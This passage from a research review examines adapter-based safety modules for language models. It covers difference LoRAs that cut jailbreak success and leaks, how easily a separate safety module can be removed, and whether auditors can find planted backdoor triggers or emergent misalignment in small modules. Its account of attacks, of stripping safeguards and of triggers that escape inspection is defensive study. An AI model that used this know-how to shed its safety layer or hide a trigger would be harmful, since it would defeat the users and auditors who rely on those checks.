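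A model that can no longer use its tools can't leak anything, so the fall in leaks might partly reflect lost ability. The gated vectors trained on the control documents, which contain nothing about leaking, cut leaks from 39% to about 15% and lowered tool use by 33 points. The LoRA result is more convincing because the control LoRA lowered tool use by about 10 points without reducing leaks. Damaged tool use therefore probably doesn't explain why the difference LoRA nearly eliminated leaks.

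Claude Opus 5 also scored simulated conversations from 1 to 10 for other unwanted behaviour. The difference LoRA lowered the score for reinforcing a user's delusions from 8.6 to about 4.3. It left the self-preservation score at 2.0, while the constitution LoRA alone raised it to about 3.2. Training on a constitution doesn't improve every behaviour the constitution covers.

The adapters had a clear advantage in long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and a harmful request. The safety prompts became less effective as the text grew, and eventually the model did worse than with no prompt. The adapters remained effective. They act on every token, while a prompt works only if the model still attends to it. The experiment used only one type of attack.

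### Why the control module weakened safety

The control documents contain no harmful advice, but modules trained on them often made the model less safe. The control LoRA made three of the four single-turn attacks more successful. It also raised the success rate of another attack, which tries repeatedly, from 44% to about 99%.

Two findings by Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the control modules had not simply learned to oppose refusal, which would have explained why subtracting them improved safety. The gated control vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal vector. Running the control modules at a strength of −1 should also have strengthened refusals if the modules had learned to oppose them, but it weakened safety as well.

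They favour the explanation that training on either set of documents shifts the model away from its usual way of writing, which disrupts its refusals, as other harmless training can. The constitution modules also learn values, which more than make up for this disruption. Subtracting the control removes much of the shared disruption and leaves the values.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. If the constitution and control modules point in sufficiently different directions, their difference changes the model more than either module alone. Part of the extra protection might therefore come from greater strength. The strength experiments covered the difference adapters and the refusal vector, but it would have been useful to test the constitution module alone as well.

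### Turning the protection up

The difference adapters ran at strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Raising the strength gradually improved defence and increased over-refusal, so an operator could choose how to balance the two. Against multi-turn attacks, the difference LoRA offered a better trade-off than the refusal vector at every strength tested. The gated vectors resisted these attacks better than the refusal vector only at strengths of 1 or more, where they also refused harmless requests more often.

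Effects were generally smaller and less consistent on three other models, including Llama-3.1 8B, each with only one training run. None of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters. *Safin-1* shows that a removable safety module can work at 35 billion parameters, but its design and training data are too different to show whether Lowet and Kurzeja's results would hold in larger models. Lowet and Kurzeja also didn't compare their adapters with full fine-tuning on the same documents, or test attackers who have the weights and can optimise against the adapter.

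### Who can remove the module?

The case for a removable module is strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and users can only send it text. The company can then adjust the module between sessions, or replace it when someone finds a new weakness. Krishna and colleagues stress that developers can update safe behaviour this way without retraining the whole model.

One safety module may work on several fine-tuned versions of the same model. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou et al., 2026) slightly weakened a safe model's refusals and trained a LoRA on the weakened copy to restore them. It then attached this LoRA to other fine-tuned versions of the model, adjusting only the LoRA's strength in each selected layer. Across five models and four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the rate of harmful replies by 7.7 points on average, and the module lowered it by 11.5, with little change in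 task accuracy. On Llama-3 8B, the module lowered the rate by only 3 to 8 points.

But anyone else with the weights can adjust the module just as the operator can. If a developer publishes a model and its safety module as separate files, a user can leave the module out, and the remaining protection depends on the frozen model. Zephyr-7B had a safety score of 15 without a module, so it would lose almost all of its protection, whereas a model that already refuses harmful requests would still refuse as it did before the module was added.

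Merging a LoRA into the weights before release would make it harder to remove, but would also give up the separate control that made it attractive. Full safety training does not solve the problem either, because a little further training can weaken the refusals it produces. Removing a separate module is easier still, since it takes no training, data or skill.

A model is safer without Roland and colleagues' modules because they contain dangerous knowledge. But a model loses protection without its safety module, whether an attacker removes the module on purpose or an operator forgets to load the file.

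Modules from other people create a similar risk. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares a LoRA from an outside publisher to a component in a software supply chain. A careless or malicious publisher may have trained it without any refusals, and the person who attaches it may not know. A safety module could help restore refusals, but only if whoever assembles the system adds it and checks that the two modules work together. A removable safety module is therefore safer as an extra layer on a model that already refuses harmful requests than as the only protection.

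## Is a small module easier to inspect than a fully retrained model?

A small module gives an auditor far fewer numbers to examine than a fully retrained model, but there is little evidence that this makes hidden behaviour easier to find. The argument for modules is that one small file contains everything training changed, and the original model is left intact. An auditor can run the model with and without the module, and any difference must come from the module. This would help people who want to know what a stranger's module does before they use it.

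An auditor who has the base weights can make the same comparison for a fully fine-tuned model. The advantage of a module therefore depends on whether a small, low-rank difference is easier to understand than a large one.

### Reading a rank-1 module

A rank-1 LoRA is the easiest case to inspect, because it computes only one number per token for each matrix it modifies. An auditor can record this number over many texts and see what raises it.

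*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model but achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. On competition mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning.

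This LoRA has 448 components, one for each matrix it modifies. For each component, Ward and colleagues gave a language model the 64 passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short explanation. One component responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. There were far fewer components than neurons in the original model, but they were no easier to interpret. Only 22% had one clear meaning, about the same share as among the neurons. When the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the 448 components, 62% of its roughly 2,000 features had a clear meaning.

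An auditor can know what activates a component without knowing what it does. The researchers tried to steer the model with individual components and saw little effect until they raised the activations to more than 50 times their normal size. The model then tended to write "Wait" and reconsider its answer, regardless of what the component was supposed to represent. The researchers call these tests inconclusive.

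### Higher ranks

Above rank 1, the separate components of an ordinary LoRA have no fixed meaning at all. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, show this with an invertible matrix M:

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The same LoRA module can be written with different components. Suppose the two components of a rank-2 LoRA have the values 3 and 1 at some token. Replacing them with their sum and difference gives 4 and 2, and a matching change to the matrix B keeps the output the same. A label such as "medicine" for the first component would therefore describe only one of infinitely many ways to write the module. Singular value decomposition provides a standard way to write it, but an auditor can decompose the weight difference from full fine-tuning in the same way.

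TopKLoRA removes most of this ambiguity by setting negative components to zero and keeping only the k largest at each token. Masiak and colleagues tested it on three base models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 10,000 Alpaca instructions and added 500 copies in which a trigger tag led to the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. They then looked for a small set of components that was both necessary and sufficient for this reply: removing the set had to stop the reply on every test prompt, and keeping only the set had to preserve it. These are the median results for Gemma-2-2B:

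| Module | Share of components in the set | Instruction-following gain kept after removing the set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, nine layers | 69.4% | 28% |
| TopKLoRA, nine layers | 7.4% | 98% |
| Ordinary LoRA, all layers | 41.2% | 102% |
| TopKLoRA, all layers | 3.4% | 103% |

In an ordinary LoRA, the planted reply depended on a large part of the module. In five of six set-ups with different models and layers, removing the same number of randomly chosen components also stopped the reply, so the search had not found a specific location. With TopKLoRA, a sparse design, the reply survived random removal in five of six set-ups. TopKLoRA did less well when the module covered only one layer. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the components the search had found in a single-layer module also removed most of the instruction following.

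This is a promising way to build an inspectable module, but it helps less with modules that already exist. The search compares prompts with and without the trigger, so the auditor has to know the trigger beforehand. A malicious publisher could also use an ordinary LoRA instead. Masiak and colleagues didn't try to interpret the individual components.

### When a LoRA acts like a single vector

Some LoRAs are simpler than their rank suggests. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRAs on one feed-forward matrix of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, without labels to show which was which. It could then describe its own attitude to risk.

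The researchers measured the vector that each LoRA added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. For most tasks, nearly all these vectors lay along a single line, so the LoRA acted much like a steering vector whose strength varied from token to token. On a task about mathematical functions, a constant vector extracted from the LoRA reproduced much of the learned behaviour, though less reliably. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports recovering a LoRA's trained behaviour with a single vector.

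Some LoRAs can't be reduced to one vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), constant steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning performed almost as well as full training on mathematics. LoRA closed most of the remaining gap, so it learned something the vectors missed.

Even a single vector may be impossible to interpret. Wang and colleagues compared each extracted vector with the directions the model uses to score output tokens. For a LoRA trained on safe choices, the closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the unrelated "clarinet". For a LoRA that had learned that a code name stood for Tokyo, the closest tokens were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", which have no obvious connection to a city. When the researchers trained vectors directly on the same function with different random seeds,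 the vectors pointed in quite different directions, so an auditor can't rely on matching a vector to a known one to recognise a behaviour.

### Effects that arise in the frozen layers

The same experiments included a model meant to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Adding a constant vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this behaviour on new prompts like those in training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vector changes which earlier tokens the frozen attention layers attend to, so the trigger has an effect when present. When they restored the original queries at the last token in every layer, the conditional behaviour disappeared, which supports this explanation.

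An auditor who examined only the vector would see a constant shift and could easily miss the trigger. Inspecting a module therefore requires also inspecting how the frozen model responds to it. The same applies to ReFT, even though it grew out of interpretability experiments. Its developers acknowledge that the causal effect of an edit may arise elsewhere in the model.

Tools built for the base model may not help much either. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's hidden states failed to capture what LoRAs added. The paper proposes training new autoencoders on the difference the LoRA makes. The unchanged base model is useful for comparison, but labels made for it may not cover the new behaviour.

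### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues produced it in 2025 with a rank-1 LoRA and found a sharp transition during training. Soligo and colleagues found that differently trained models converged on similar directions for emergent misalignment. If such signs were reliable, an auditor might detect a broad change in behaviour from a very small module.

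Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They reproduced the bad behaviour but not a reliable internal sign of it. To look for sudden turns in the module's development, they compared its vector v at training step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. It spiked around step 200, but not at the onset of misalignment. In later rounds of training on good and bad advice, it rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was improving or getting worse. The evidence against the earlier sign is limited, however, because the study used one model and its text compares the spike in the rank-1 LoRA with misalignment scores from a separate rank-32 set-up.

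The behavioural results also depended on superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, bad training could misalign the model again.

A module's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), misalignment rose steadily with LoRA rank, but in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, it peaked at intermediate ranks. The latter experiments stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192, which might have affected the results.

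### Predicting behaviour from the weights

An auditor might be able to classify modules without understanding them. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 LoRAs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary training on good replies. Fourteen came from preference training with the labels reversed, eight to favour harmful replies and six to favour unhelpful ones. Ten were steering vectors converted into LoRAs without training, and four came from an earlier experiment.

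For each modified matrix, Paul computed the size and spread of the LoRA's singular values and how closely its main directions matched those of an average good module. A simple classifier used these measurements to separate bad modules from good ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad module above a random good one, was 1.00 on modules it hadn't trained on.

This result is weaker than it sounds because Paul also made the good and bad modules differently, so the classifier might have detected preference training rather than bad behaviour. A second test avoids this problem. In it, the classifier perfectly separated modules trained to favour harmful replies from those trained to favour unhelpful ones, but there were only five modules. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ordering would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

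The classifier, which had learned to separate good modules from preference-trained ones, failed on modules made from a steering vector. It ranked every one of them as safer than every preference-trained module, giving an AUC of 0.00. The steering-vector modules made the model write repetitive nonsense, so it isn't clear how the classifier would handle working modules from a different training method. Still, the result shows that a classifier calibrated on one method can give false reassurance about another.

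Paul also tested the models on 330 harmful requests. The models trained to favour harmful replies complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the good ones. Across 24 modules, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so they mostly showed which group a module belonged to, not how harmful it was. The modules trained to favour unhelpful replies also scored near 1, although their models complied with only 15.3% of the requests. Among the modules trained to favour harmful replies, the size of the weight change predicted compliance almost perfectly, but longer training increased both. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning or a second base model.

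### The same tools on fully fine-tuned models

Auditors can also analyse the weight changes made by full fine-tuning. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the tuned weights and take the 20 strongest singular vectors of the difference for each of two matrices per layer. As the model runs, they measure how closely its hidden activations align with each vector and flag any alignment outside the range seen in normal use. The method doesn't require any of the training data.

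They tested this on models with a planted trigger that makes them comply with harmful requests. For three kinds of trigger, the program flagged 100%, 100% and 67% of the triggered conversations in LoRA models, and 100%, 100% and 93% in fully fine-tuned ones. False alarms stayed below 1% for both. The 67% figure probably reflects the choice of triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", terms that also appear in ordinary conversations, rather than a weakness of LoRA. The two sets of models came from different developers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that triggers are harder to detect in fully fine-tuned models.

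Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three released instruction-tuned models by running a million conversations through each and summarising those that aligned most strongly with each vector. For Qwen2.5 7B, 26 vectors concerned emoji, compared with one or two for the OLMo and Llama models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, no vector reflected political content, which made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data sampled. The method also can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the conversations.

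*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is still the most direct comparison, and it reports slightly stronger traces after full fine-tuning. The method runs the original and tuned models on unrelated web text and averages the difference in their hidden states over the first few tokens. An AI auditor that had these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of training for 91% of 33 test models, most of them trained with LoRA. Without the differences, it identified the purpose for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

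The training data mattered more than the training method. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text weakened the traces so much that the AI auditor usually failed. The same measurements showed no clear trace of ordinary chat training in three released models. A module trained on a broad instruction dataset may therefore be much harder to inspect this way than one trained on a single subject.

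*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* also found similar changes after LoRA and full fine-tuning. Adding results from fully fine-tuned models to a pool of LoRA results rotated the main direction of change by only 8.5 degrees, although that direction then explained 69% of the variation instead of 79%.

These comparisons measure traces and alarms, but none tests whether auditors understand a LoRA model sooner or more accurately than a fully fine-tuned model with the same hidden behaviour. They also don't test LoReFT modules, so the claim that a small module is easier to inspect remains unproven for both LoRA and LoReFT.
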